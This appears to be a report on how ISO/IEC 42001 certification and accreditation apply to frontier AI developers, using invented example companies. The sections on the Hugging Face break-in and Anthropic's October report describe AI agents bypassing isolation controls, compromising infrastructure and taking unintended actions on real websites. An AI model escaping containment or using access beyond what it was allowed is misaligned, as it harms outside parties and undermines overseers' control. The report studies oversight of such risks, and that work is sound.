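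Using the client's own documents as criteria can make an audit stricter. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, sets thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards. They cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. An auditor can ask for evidence that the safeguards were in place when a model crossed a threshold, and record a nonconformity if they weren't, but only if the policy is part of Anthropic's AI management system. Anthropic describes accredited certification as independent validation of its "risk frameworks", but does not state whether the auditors examined this policy.

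A developer can also change its documents. If Pellow relaxes a threshold through its normal approval procedure, the auditors will compare its conduct with the new threshold.

### Conforming while accepting too much risk

Suppose Pellow's risk criteria allow each new model up to a 1% chance of a loss of control that kills a very large number of people. Its staff assess the next model, document every scenario they can think of, and estimate the chance at 0.5%. They choose controls, and the designated managers accept the remaining risk. Pellow also meets its objective of finishing the tests before launch.

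The auditors could properly conclude that the system conforms, that the controls follow from the risk assessment, and that Pellow achieved its objectives. But if Pellow releases four such models a year, each with an independent 0.5% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years is almost 10%. Most outsiders would surely reject that risk. The auditors may too, but they can't record a nonconformity, because no requirement in ISO/IEC 42001 forbids a 1% threshold.

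When evidence suggests an "immediate and significant risk", the audit team leader must report it to the client and, if possible, to the certification body, which may change or end the audit. Neither standard requires the team to alert a regulator, and the confidentiality rules allow this only with the client's written consent or when the law requires disclosure.

Defenders of the standard can point to a stricter rule. The certification body must ensure that the client's risk assessment and risk treatment adequately reflect the client's activities and extend to the boundaries of the certified scope. Under this rule, Pellow could not assess only biased answers and privacy while building a model that might help someone make a weapon. An auditor could also object to the 0.5% if it came from a show of hands in a meeting, because such a guess hardly reflects the company's activities.

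This rule hinders a developer that omits a risk or estimates it carelessly. It does not help with the 1% threshold, because Pellow can describe its activities accurately and still accept more danger than other people would. ISO/IEC 42006 allows certification to require documents besides ISO/IEC 42001, so a scheme for frontier developers could set a limit on acceptable risk. Without one, the auditors have to use Pellow's threshold.

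### Who draws the boundary

The client proposes what the certificate should cover. The certification body must then ensure that this scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, and that the statement of applicability reflects it. ISO/IEC 42006 even says that the statement of applicability "defines the scope of certification", which is odd because that document is a list of controls. The audit report must include a conclusion on whether the scope is appropriate.

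Pellow's scope covers developing its commercial model and selling it as a service. The company also has a research group that trains experimental models and lets AI agents run experiments on them. Pellow could argue that this work is outside the scope because it does not sell the results. An auditor could answer that the scope includes development, and that an experimental model may become next year's product. ISO/IEC 42006 does not settle when an experimental model enters the scope. A model that Pellow never intends to sell, such as one that speeds up its own research, could most easily stay outside the scope, even if it were the company's most capable model.

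The certifier must also look at connections across the boundary of the scope. If the client shares computers, databases or networks with activities outside the scope, or outsources a function, its risk assessment has to include these connections. Pellow's research group and product team use the same computing clusters, so Pellow would have to consider whether an experimental agent could tamper with the commercial model. The rule seems mainly intended to protect the certified system, so it is less clear that Pellow would have to consider what the same agent might do to another company.

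If a certified client seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements in one part of its scope, the certification body must remove that part from the certificate. A developer with poor controls on internal use could lose certification for internal use but keep it for its products. It would have to correct its advertising, but customers might not notice the change unless they compared the old scope with the new one.

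### What the client may hold back

ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires clients to arrange access to all processes, areas, records and staff that the auditors need. ISO/IEC 42006 makes some allowance for confidentiality. Before the audit, the certification body asks whether the client will withhold any relevant information, such as source code, raw data or records of how well controls work, because it is confidential or sensitive. It then decides whether it can audit the system adequately without that information. If it can't, it must tell the client that the audit cannot take place until suitable access is arranged. The certification body and the client also agree on safeguards for the sensitive material that the auditors see.

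Suppose Pellow wants to withhold three things:

- The model weights. This should be acceptable, since an auditor can check how Pellow protects the weights without having a copy.
- The questions in its biological-weapons test. Pellow has a good security reason, but an expert who can't see the questions can't tell whether they are too easy. Reading them on a locked computer at Pellow's office might satisfy both sides.
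- All records of an unreleased model. If that model is within the scope, it is hard to see how the auditors could reach a conclusion about it.

The standard does not define an adequate audit. The certifier also has to decide before it has seen the withheld material, so it may depend on Pellow's description of it. A certificate does not have to list what the client withheld. The audit report has to mention unresolved issues and departures from the audit plan, but few outsiders will read it.

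A published investigation can be more open about its limits. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined a security incident at OpenAI. They begin by stating that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Readers can at least see that the investigators considered the effect of redactions and what they concluded.

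The presence of a guide can also limit what auditors learn from interviews. Each auditor normally has a guide, who arranges meetings and may witness the audit on the client's behalf. The audit team must make sure that guides do not interfere, and the team leader and the client can agree to do without them. A guide's presence hardly matters when the question is about document control, but an engineer may be less frank about whether managers have ever overruled the safety team if a colleague is listening.

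### What a sample can find

Even with full access, auditors examine only a sample. Suppose Pellow has 200 records of internal test runs, each of which needed an approval, and the auditors pick 20 at random. If staff skipped the approval for ten of the 200, the auditors have about a 66% chance of finding at least one. If staff skipped it only once, the chance is 10%.

Sampling is therefore good at finding regular failures but can easily miss a single exception, which may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Auditors can improve their chances by choosing records according to risk, as ISO/IEC 42006 intends, and starting with the most capable models and the widest permissions. That works only if Pellow's records are complete and the auditors can recognise a risky test run from its description.

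The audit report must contain a disclaimer about sampling. A certificate may contain one too, and the disclaimer on a certificate that EY CertifyPoint (2026) reissued to Google is unusually explicit. The certificate is for ISO 9001, the quality standard, but EY CertifyPoint issued it under the same general rules for certifiers. It states that, because certification relies on samples, the document is "not meant to express any form of assurance on the performance" of the certified organisation, and that certification gives no immunity from legal obligations. The second page limits the scope to developing, deploying and supporting software for enterprise customers of Google Cloud Platform and Google Workspace.

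### What the public gets to see

The audit report goes to the client. The certification body must keep what it learns confidential, except for information that the client has published or that the certification body has told the client it will publish. It may share more with its accreditation body if their contract allows this. Anyone can ask the certification body whether a certificate is valid and what its scope is, although in exceptional cases, such as for security reasons, a client can have some of this information restricted. An outsider can therefore usually find out what a certificate covers, but not how many minor nonconformities the auditors found.

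An AIMS certificate has to name the client, its location, the standard, the certifier, the scope and the relevant dates. It also gives the version of the statement of applicability, a document that readers of the certificate may not be able to see. It must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services.

This last rule exists because the auditors did not test any product. A company may advertise that it has a certified management system, but it must not put the certification mark on a product or imply that the certifier has approved one. If it does, the certifier must act, and can go as far as withdrawing the certificate.

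Companies' announcements sometimes blur the distinction between certifying a management system and certifying an AI service. Manfra (2024), in *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified*, told customers that the certificate gives further assurance that Google's AI services "meet the industry standards for quality, safety, and ethical considerations". A management-system audit does not establish that a service meets those standards. CEPA calls ISO/IEC 42001 "AI's first global trust mark", which is a fair description of how customers may use it, but the rules forbid using it as a mark on the AI itself.

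### The developers' certificates

Five large AI developers have told the public different amounts about their certificates.

| Company | Publicly described coverage | Certifier named | Accreditation body named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its AI management system, with no further scope in the announcement | Schellman | ANAB |
| OpenAI | Consumer and business AI products and models, as producer and provider | None | None |
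| Google | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app | None | None |
| Microsoft | Named products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot and Azure AI Foundry Models | Mastermind | International Accreditation Service (IAS) |
| IBM | Granite language models | Schellman | ANAB |

Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate in January 2025 and referred readers to its Trust Center for a copy. A help page lists the certificate among the credentials for Anthropic's commercial products, such as Claude for Work, and offers compliance documents on request. This suggests that the scope includes those products, but it leaves open whether the scope extends to research models or to the staff's own use of Claude. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) confirms the standard but gives no scope.

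The wording in OpenAI's *Security & privacy* is the broadest, since it includes models as well as products. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) shows which enterprise products three other audit programmes cover, but it has no column for ISO/IEC 42001. The introduction to OpenAI's *Trust Portal* names four other ISO standards but not ISO/IEC 42001. A customer who wants to know whether the certificate covers a particular product would have to interpret the one sentence in *Security & privacy*.

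Google lists the products but does not name the certifier, and refers readers to IAF CertSearch, a database of certificates. Google DeepMind, the laboratory that develops the Gemini models, is not on the list. The certificate may cover some of its work, because the Gemini app runs on those models, but the list does not show how much.

Microsoft's certificates cover specific products. The first was for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat (Bell, 2025, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification*). In July 2025, Microsoft added Security Copilot and Azure AI Foundry Models, which include the OpenAI models it offers through Azure. By May 2026, eight products were covered, including GitHub Copilot, according to the Polish technology site CentrumXP. Microsoft's certificate presumably concerns how Microsoft manages the OpenAI models it sells, so a customer interested in how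 OpenAI trained and tested them would need to look at OpenAI's certificate.

IBM's certification covers one family of language models, the narrowest scope of the five. Gauthier and Leist report in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* that the process took under three months and produced no nonconformities. Microsoft 365 Copilot's second yearly audit, in 2026, also produced no nonconformities, and no suggestions for improvement (Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test*). These results could mean that both companies manage AI very well, or that the auditors were not very thorough. Microsoft at least gives readers a way to judge by directing them, in its overview of the certification, to the audit report as well as the certificate.

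Google announced its certificate in December 2024, Anthropic in January 2025, and Microsoft its first in March 2025, all before ISO/IEC 42006 was final.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI later acknowledged that experimental models had bypassed controls meant to isolate them from the internet. The models had also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data or how its products worked. California sued the company in November, alleging that its safeguards and monitoring were inadequate. OpenAI responded that the case targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California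 sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

The published scope of OpenAI's certificate can be read as either including or excluding the evaluation. If "consumer and business" describes the models as well as the products, an experimental model in a research environment may be outside the scope. But OpenAI is certified as a producer of AI, and testing a model is a normal part of producing one, so the evaluation was arguably inside the scope if the models were candidates for release. Even on the narrower reading, OpenAI would have had to consider the connections between its research infrastructure and its certified products.

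If the evaluation was in scope, the certificate would have meant that OpenAI had a process for identifying such risks, had chosen controls to match its assessment, and was following its own procedures as far as the auditors' sample showed, but it would not have meant that the isolation would hold.

The break-in alone therefore does not show that the certifier made a mistake. It would be stronger evidence if the auditors had missed earlier warnings. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. If any of these incidents came before an audit that covered the testing, the auditors should have asked about them, because incident records are among the best evidence of whether controls work. But OpenAI has not published the dates or findings of its audits.

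*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also alleges OpenAI refused to give state investigators detailed information about all the incidents. A certification body cannot compel a client to hand over records, but it can refuse or suspend a certificate the client wants, which gives it some leverage if it knows which records to ask for.

After an incident, certification also works differently from a specialist investigation. When auditors find a nonconformity, the client analyses the cause and the certifier reviews that analysis. After the break-in, Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises to understand the agents' behaviour for themselves. The Decoder reported that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent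 researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigation. That review might suit a certifier with the right experts and enough time.

Hugging Face could complain to OpenAI's certifier, though it would first have to find out who that is. The certifier would have to consider whether OpenAI's management system was effective, and could carry out an audit at short notice. It would then decide with OpenAI and Hugging Face whether to publish the outcome.

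### Anthropic's October report

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. The company judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

In 2025, Anthropic described its certified framework as including "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended". Its announcement doesn't make clear whether the certificate's scope includes evaluations and internal use or is limited to commercial products. If evaluations and internal use are included, the auditors should have examined how Anthropic controls what Claude can access during both. Otherwise, they may have had no reason to.

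A management system is supposed to make a company find problems, report them and change its controls. Anthropic's response is consistent with a working system, though the company might have responded the same way without a certificate. If evaluations are in scope, auditors should check at the next surveillance audit whether the new restrictions work. The public would probably learn only that the certificate was still valid.

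## Impartiality when the audited company pays

Anyone who sees only a valid certificate has to trust that the certifier judged the company fairly, even though the company chose the certifier and paid its fee. The 2006 edition of the general standard for certifiers, quoted in *Audit fees and auditor independence* (Dogui, Boiral and Heras-Saizarbitoria, 2014), already described payment by the client as a potential threat to impartiality. The current rules deal with that threat mainly by limiting what else a certifier may do for the client.

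### What a certifier may not do

ISO/IEC 17021-1, as NABCB reproduces it, forbids a certification body from offering management-system consultancy to anyone, or internal audits to the clients it certifies. The ban also covers the rest of the certification body's legal entity and any company it controls.

The rule is different when the consultant is a sister company of the certifier, under the same parent. If such a company helps Pellow AI, the invented frontier developer, write its risk procedures, the standard treats this as a significant threat to impartiality. The recognised safeguard is for the certifier to wait two years after the consultancy ends before certifying Pellow. The same gap is recognised for a certifier that previously did the client's internal audits, and for employees who previously advised the client. The word "recognised" seems to allow other safeguards, so a certifier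 could try to persuade its accreditation body that separate offices and staff are enough.

ISO/IEC 42006 adds to these bans for clients who want an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The certifier may not advise them on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management, or serve as their external data protection officer. It also may not recommend specific solutions for their AI systems, products or services. Halden Recruit, the invented hiring-software company, might run into these limits in three ways:

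- Halden's compliance manager attends a public course that the certifier teaches. The standard allows this as long as the teacher gives only generic, publicly available information. It does not extend the permission to a course for Halden alone.
- The certifier visits Halden before the audit to find out what it will have to examine and whether the company is ready. This is also allowed, but the visit may not produce advice.
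- An auditor notices that Halden's impact assessments say little about older applicants. The auditor may point out that there is room for improvement, but may not tell Halden which bias-testing tool to buy.

Halden also could not pay the certifier for an internal audit by calling it a "gap assessment", because ISO/IEC 42006 forbids certifiers to avoid the ban by renaming the work.

Under these rules, a certifier's virologist who finds a weakness in one of Pellow's tests can't design a better one for the company, which is a drawback in a field with few experts.

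ISO/IEC 42006 also requires certifiers to have insurance or an equivalent, with cover in proportion to their clients' turnover. The cover is for harm that results from a breach of the organisation's duties under ISO/IEC 42001 and, according to a note, is not product liability cover.

The certifier must identify threats to its impartiality that the bans do not cover, such as those from its ownership, its finances or commissions for finding clients, and show how it reduces them. It must consult a balanced range of interested parties, who can include regulators and non-governmental organisations. Its top management then decides whether the remaining risk of bias is acceptable, much as its clients decide how much AI risk to accept.

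### What the client still controls

The client chooses the certifier, negotiates the contract and pays the fee. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the certifier to examine its sources of income and show that financial pressure does not compromise its impartiality, but sets no limit on how much of that income may come from one client.

The client also has some influence over who does the audit. The certifier must give the client the auditors' names, and their backgrounds on request, early enough for the client to object. The certifier has to change the team if the objection is "valid", but the clause does not define the word. Pellow might object to a researcher who has publicly criticised its safety record. If that researcher is the only team member who can judge capability tests, the objection could damage the audit more than a discount on the fee would.

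A client that dislikes its certifier can move to another. The new certifier must obtain enough information to make its own decision, and if it relies on earlier audits, it needs evidence of how the client dealt with past nonconformities. A client that instead applies as a new client has less to explain, because ISO/IEC 17021-1 does not require applicants to disclose whether another certifier has turned them down.

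Someone other than the auditor must make the certification decision, which prevents an auditor who has become too friendly with the client from granting the certificate alone. This commercial pressure remains, however, because the decision-maker works for the same certifier, or for a company it controls, and the certifier loses the customer if it refuses certification.

### Rich clients in short supply

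A certifier with thousands of ordinary clients loses little revenue when one leaves. Losing a frontier developer would hurt more, because there are few of them and their names impress other customers. Pellow would probably also need certificates for information security and privacy, so a dispute over its AI management system could lose the certifier several contracts.

The AI audit may not cost much. At an assumed $2,000 per auditor day, Pellow's 30.5 days would bring the certifier $61,000. For a small specialist firm that earns $500,000 a year from other clients, that is about 11% of its income. If the firm insisted on 100 days, Pellow's share would rise to about 29%. A more thorough audit would make a small certifier more dependent on the company it is auditing.

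Brundage and colleagues note that other fields often consider an auditor's independence threatened when one client provides 10% or 15% of its annual fees. Because there are so few frontier developers, they doubt that frontier auditors could always stay below that, and suggest that the limit might have to be higher. Auditors with other kinds of clients would find it easier to stay below the limit, which is an advantage for large certifiers that also audit hospitals and factories. But size does not fully protect an auditor's independence. Dogui and colleagues point to Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms until its role in the Enron scandal.

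The experts may have their own conflicts of interest, since many hold shares in frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues note that former employees can find it hard to sell shares in a private company at short notice. They would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company they audit, but let other team members do so if they disclose it. ISO/IEC 17021-1 is stricter as written. It requires everyone who works for the certifier to disclose possible conflicts, and the certifier may not use a person who has disclosed one unless it can show that no conflict exists. A former Pellow researcher with Pellow shares would therefore probably have to stay off the audit, even if nobody else understood the company's tests as well.

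### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on what happens when the audited company pays the auditor comes from Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how auditors were chosen, paid and checked (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions three times a year. As safeguards, auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their licences every two years, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could remove auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost roughly 40,000 rupees to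 carry out, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system, and the other 240 continued to hire their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
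3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the engineers' earned more, with fees from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Under the old system, the auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but engineers who repeated the measurements found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

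The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors do not explain the change. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their pollution.

The researchers introduced the first three parts together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, repeat checks would be less effective if plants could still choose a lenient auditor, and a higher fee without checks would leave room for bribes. They found some non-experimental evidence that linking auditors' pay to accuracy in the second year helped further.

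Duflo and colleagues caution that the results may not apply elsewhere. An AI management system has no equivalent of a smoke reading that a second engineer can repeat with the same instrument. Two honest auditors may disagree about whether Pellow's risk assessment is adequate, so a biased auditor can defend a finding as a matter of judgement. This could make bias easier to commit and harder to prove. On the other hand, Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, so the plants had a stronger reason to want false reports than most applicants for a voluntary certificate.

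### Who pays for factory inspections

A larger study, *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* by Short, Toffel and Hugill, found a smaller effect. It analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, which one large auditing company carried out between 2004 and 2009. The auditors checked whether suppliers to international brands followed codes of conduct on matters such as child labour, working hours and fire safety.

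When the factory or its agent paid for the audit, the auditors recorded 8% fewer violations than when the brand paid (an average of 5.9 instead of 6.5). They also recorded 4% fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before. Both percentages come from comparing audits of the same factory at different times, so lasting differences between factories do not explain them.

The study was observational, and nobody repeated the audits to find the true number of violations. Brands nearly always decided who would pay. If they asked factories to pay once conditions had improved, some of the difference would reflect those improvements. Interviewees told the researchers that brands did not base the decision on violation rates or improvement.

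The brands' involvement may have kept the effect of payment small. They usually decided which factories to audit, so the auditing company had to satisfy them even when a factory paid. A frontier developer that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate chooses and pays the certifier itself, and its customers have no say in the contract. Payment could therefore have a larger effect on these audits, though nobody seems to have measured it.

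Teams also recorded about one more violation per audit when their best-trained member had taken seven more of the company's courses. Short and colleagues found no clear effect of postgraduate degrees. For certifiers of AI companies, the training result is a reason to worry about competence and payment together, because an auditor has to notice a problem before any pressure to ignore it can matter.

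### What certifiers say in their defence

Evidence on management-system certifiers is weaker and consists mostly of interviews. Dogui and colleagues interviewed 36 people in Canada who worked with ISO 14001, the environmental management standard. The interviewees included auditors, managers of certification bodies, consultants, certified companies and three assessors from the Standards Council of Canada (SCC).

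About 55% of them, including all 15 auditors, said that payment by the client did not harm independence. They said that the client pays for the audit whether or not it gets the certificate, and that individual auditors neither negotiate the fee nor earn more from larger contracts. Some clients want a strict audit because it helps them improve. A certifier that gives in to pressure also risks its reputation and SCC sanctions, which can ultimately lead to the loss of its accreditation. A study of financial auditors that Dogui and colleagues cite gives this view some support. It found that auditors who depended more on a client's fees were no less willing to qualify their opinions.

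About a quarter of interviewees disagreed. One freelance auditor estimated that certifiers stretched the limits of what was acceptable in 30% of cases because they feared losing the client. This is one person's impression, but the auditor had little to gain from sharing it. Dogui and colleagues suspect that the more reassuring answers partly reflect the interviewees' dependence on the present system.

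About a third of their interviewees said that large companies could put pressure on certifiers, such as by threatening to cancel a contract. But two-thirds of the auditors who discussed the matter said their strictness depended partly on a client's size and resources, and they tended to be more lenient with small firms. Large companies could pay for enough audit time. A frontier developer might therefore get a stricter audit than Halden, at least until a finding threatened the developer's certificate.

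Dogui and Boiral (2013), in *Permanence de l’auditeur et indépendance de l’audit ISO 14 001*, found that no formal rules governed the rotation of ISO 14001 auditors, so the client's wishes prevailed. *Certification bodies’ interpretation and application of the ISO 19011 audit process guidelines* (2024) described inconsistent and unethical practices in quality audits as common enough to make companies question the audits' value.

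The argument from reputation is strongest when outsiders can find out that an auditor was wrong. In Gujarat, auditors already risked losing their licences, but many still filed false reports when nobody checked their measurements. Their customers were the plants they audited, so a reputation for leniency could bring in work. A certifier's reputation with the wider public may matter more to a frontier developer, which wants a certificate that people believe. But audit reports are confidential, and a weak audit of catastrophic-risk governance might have no visible consequences for years. A failure bad enough to embarrass the certifier would already have caused harm.

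### Which remedies are possible now

An accreditation body could adopt parts of the Gujarat system without new rules, but not the parts that stop the client from choosing and paying the auditor.

| Remedy | What an accreditation body could do now | What would need a new scheme or law |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat checks | Observe more audits of frontier developers and visit certified companies that agree | Unannounced second audits that a client cannot refuse |
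| Random assignment | Ask a certifier how it prevents clients from picking lenient auditors | A draw that decides which certifier audits a developer |
| Central fund | Challenge a certifier that depends heavily on one client | A common fund that pays certifiers a fixed fee |
| Pay for accuracy | Nothing similar | Higher fees for certifiers whose findings survive a repeat check |

Repeat checks are the most practical of these. Accreditation bodies already watch some client audits, and IAF (2021) lists complaints, a certifier's overall performance and rapid growth in one technical area among the factors for choosing which ones. But auditors know when an assessor is watching them. Visiting the client afterwards is closer to what the engineers did in Gujarat. IAF's *Informative Document for Market Surveillance Visits to Certified Organizations* (2012; new version 2023) covers such visits but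 does not require them. UNIDO, the United Nations agency for industrial development, has also published a method for visiting companies with ISO 9001 certificates.

At Pellow, two assessors might spend three days re-examining a sample of the original auditors' evidence. They could check whether the list of internal models was complete and whether the capability tests came before each launch. If they found three models that the auditors had missed, the accreditation body would have reason to question the certifier's work. The assessors would learn less from judging again whether a safeguard was strong enough. Pellow would have to agree to the visit, unless its contract with the certifier already required it to.

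Random assignment would require a scheme owner to approve several certifiers and draw one for each developer. It would do little if only two firms were competent, though a developer still could not reject one for being too strict. If the scheme were voluntary, Pellow could avoid the draw by getting an ordinary ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from a certifier of its choice. Only a law, or customers who insisted on the stricter certificate, could prevent that.

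A central fund faces the same difficulty, because somebody has to make developers contribute. The impartiality clauses don't require the client itself to pay, so a fund looks compatible with ISO/IEC 17021-1. A fund could also set the number of auditor days, which would stop certifiers from competing for Pellow with shorter audits. Brundage and colleagues mention other possible payers, including insurers, regulators and businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. Insurers are promising because they lose money if they misjudge a risk. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any of these models yet, because there is so little evidence on how well they work.

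Most of the people Dogui and colleagues interviewed opposed having a central fund or an outside body assign certifiers. Only three proposed such an arrangement, and none of them was an auditor or worked for a certifier. The others expected more bureaucracy, arbitrary choices, worse communication with clients and a false sense of security. One manager at a certification body thought costs would probably rise tenfold. In Gujarat, the fixed fee was almost double the usual price, and part of the increase paid for measurements that auditors should have been taking anyway.

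Regular rotation of auditors would be cheaper. Short and colleagues recommend it, citing a Californian rule that makes companies change greenhouse gas verification firms every six years. But for frontier AI, rotation could remove the few people who understand a developer's systems, and Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditors for their higher assurance levels to stay for years. A certifier could keep its specialists in place and rotate the team leader, who has the final say on the team's findings. That would need no new law, but the certifier would still need a second team leader willing to overrule a specialist who had grown too close to the client.

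## How UKAS, ANAB and other accreditation bodies check certifiers

A certifier puts its accreditation at risk if it is lenient with a rich client or sends auditors who don't understand the client's work. That risk depends on what the accreditation body examines, how often, and with which experts. Accreditation bodies work under their own international standard, ISO/IEC 17011, and the *Management Systems Accreditation Manual* (2021) describes how ANAB applies it.

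### From application to decision

Corran is an invented American certification body that already has ANAB accreditation for information security. It wants to add ISO/IEC 42001 and hopes to win Pellow AI, the invented frontier developer, as a client. ANAB treats each additional standard as a new application.

Corran completes the application and uploads its evidence. ANAB checks that it has competent assessors and experts available to assess Corran, then announces the application on its website and gives the public 30 days to comment. If Corran doesn't gain accreditation within a year, ANAB may withdraw the application.

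The next step is a document review, in which an assessor competent for the standard compares Corran's procedures with the accreditation requirements. On NABCB's checklist, for example, the certifier cites the part of its documents that deals with each requirement. NABCB's assessors then mark "yes" or "no" and add comments, and the form has space for two rounds of replies.

For the clause on confidential material, Corran might cite a procedure requiring its staff to ask clients before the audit what they intend to withhold. For the clause on technical areas, it would cite its list of AI fields and the competence it requires for each. An alert assessor could object if that list put Pellow's model in the same category as an email filter. But a "yes" in every row would show only that Corran had written suitable procedures.

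In the office assessment, ANAB checks whether Corran follows them. By then, Corran must have at least one complete client file, from the application to the certification decision and a draft certificate. It must also have done an internal audit and a management review. ANAB can do some or all of the assessment remotely.

ANAB then watches Corran's auditors at work. For a first accreditation, it observes both stages of a real audit, preferably at the same client, and sends as many assessors as Corran sends auditors, not counting technical experts. The assessors may only observe, so if Corran's auditor at Pellow accepts a one-page summary of the biological-weapons tests and moves on, they can't ask to see the test questions. They can raise the matter with Corran's team at the end and record a nonconformity against Corran, but only if they realise that a competent auditor would have asked for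 more.

Corran must resolve any nonconformities before the accreditation decision. If the assessors recommend accreditation, a subcommittee of ANAB's accreditation committee, with access to all the assessment reports, makes the decision and may attach conditions. Corran can appeal against a refusal, but the appeal covers only whether ANAB followed its own procedures.

### Surveillance and suspension

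An accreditation lasts up to five years. ANAB normally visits the certifier's office every 12 months and watches at least one audit a year for each standard, unless its rules for that standard differ. If Corran carried out 40 AI audits a year and ANAB watched one, ANAB would see 2.5% of them. ANAB chooses which one, so it could pick Pellow every time. ANAB can increase its monitoring if a certifier grows quickly, attracts complaints or has a relationship that looks like a conflict of interest.

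Pellow would find it hard to keep the assessors out. If a client refuses a witnessed audit, the certifier must remove ANAB's symbol from the client's certificate or withdraw the certificate. A client that switches certifiers to avoid a witnessed audit can't get an ANAB-accredited certificate from the new one either, and ANAB tells other accreditation bodies about the refusal.

A major nonconformity is one that raises significant doubt about the credibility of the certifier's certificates. Corran would have 30 days to explain the cause and submit a plan, and 60 days to show it had carried out the plan, unless ANAB agreed to a longer period. If Corran missed the first deadline, ANAB would suspend it immediately. In most other cases, three members of the accreditation committee would hold a hearing at which Corran and ANAB's staff would each have half an hour to make their case.

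A suspended certifier must continue its surveillance audits of existing clients but may not issue new accredited certificates. Suspension normally lasts no more than six months. If ANAB withdraws the accreditation, the certifier must notify its clients within 15 days and make every reasonable effort to withdraw their accredited certificates within 90 days. Pellow might then lose its certificate even though it had done nothing wrong, but it could transfer to another accredited certifier.

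ANAB publishes suspensions and withdrawals with a brief reason, such as non-payment or nonconformance, but the assessment reports stay confidential. Pellow's customers could therefore learn that Corran had failed to meet ANAB's requirements, but not whether Corran had misjudged Pellow.

### Legal standing and competition

UKAS is a private non-profit company that the British government has appointed as the country's sole national accreditation body. ANAB, which belongs to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), another private non-profit organisation, competes with other American accreditation bodies. These include the International Accreditation Service (IAS), which accredits Microsoft's certifier, Mastermind. *MSCB Newsletter Nov 2025* (2025), published by IAS, promotes its AI programme to certification bodies and encourages those IAS already accredits to add more standards.

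Certifiers pay the bodies that accredit them, which creates the same kind of conflict of interest that certifiers have with their own clients. ANAB charges for applications, assessments and any review of a certifier's corrective actions beyond the second. If ANAB is too strict, Corran can seek accreditation from IAS instead. UKAS faces less competition at home, but British certifiers can also seek accreditation abroad, and BSI is accredited by both ANAB and the Dutch body RvA. Nobody seems to have studied whether competition has made any accreditation body more lenient about AI.

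The US government can still choose a single accreditation body for a particular purpose. The Department of Defense has made the Cyber AB the only accreditation body for its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks how suppliers protect sensitive information. The Cyber AB has engaged ANAB to assess the inspection firms and visit them regularly, but its own committee makes the accreditation decisions (ANAB, 2025).

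A frontier scheme could divide the work in the same way. ANAB could check a certifier's impartiality, records and complaints procedure, and a specialist board could decide whether the certifier's people understand frontier models. This would combine an existing accreditation body with something like the government-backed board that Brundage and colleagues propose.

### Who checks the accreditation bodies

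Accreditation bodies evaluate one another against ISO/IEC 17011. Regional groups, such as the Asia Pacific Accreditation Cooperation (APAC), support these peer evaluations, and a body that passes can join the international recognition arrangement. ANAB may show confidential information about certifiers to evaluators who sign a nondisclosure agreement.

In January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, a non-profit society registered in New Zealand, took over IAF's arrangement and the one for laboratories and inspection that the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) had run. Existing accreditations keep their recognition, according to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026). In *The Transition to Global ACI*, ANAB says it expects the old IAF and ILAC marks to remain in use until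 at least 1 January 2029.

The new organisation is also continuing IAF's work on several rulebooks, including those on audit time and witnessed audits (Global ACI, *Bangkok 2025 Approved GA02 Resolutions*, 2025). The merger could eventually help a frontier scheme that combines laboratory tests of a model with an audit of its developer, because one organisation could recognise both parts.

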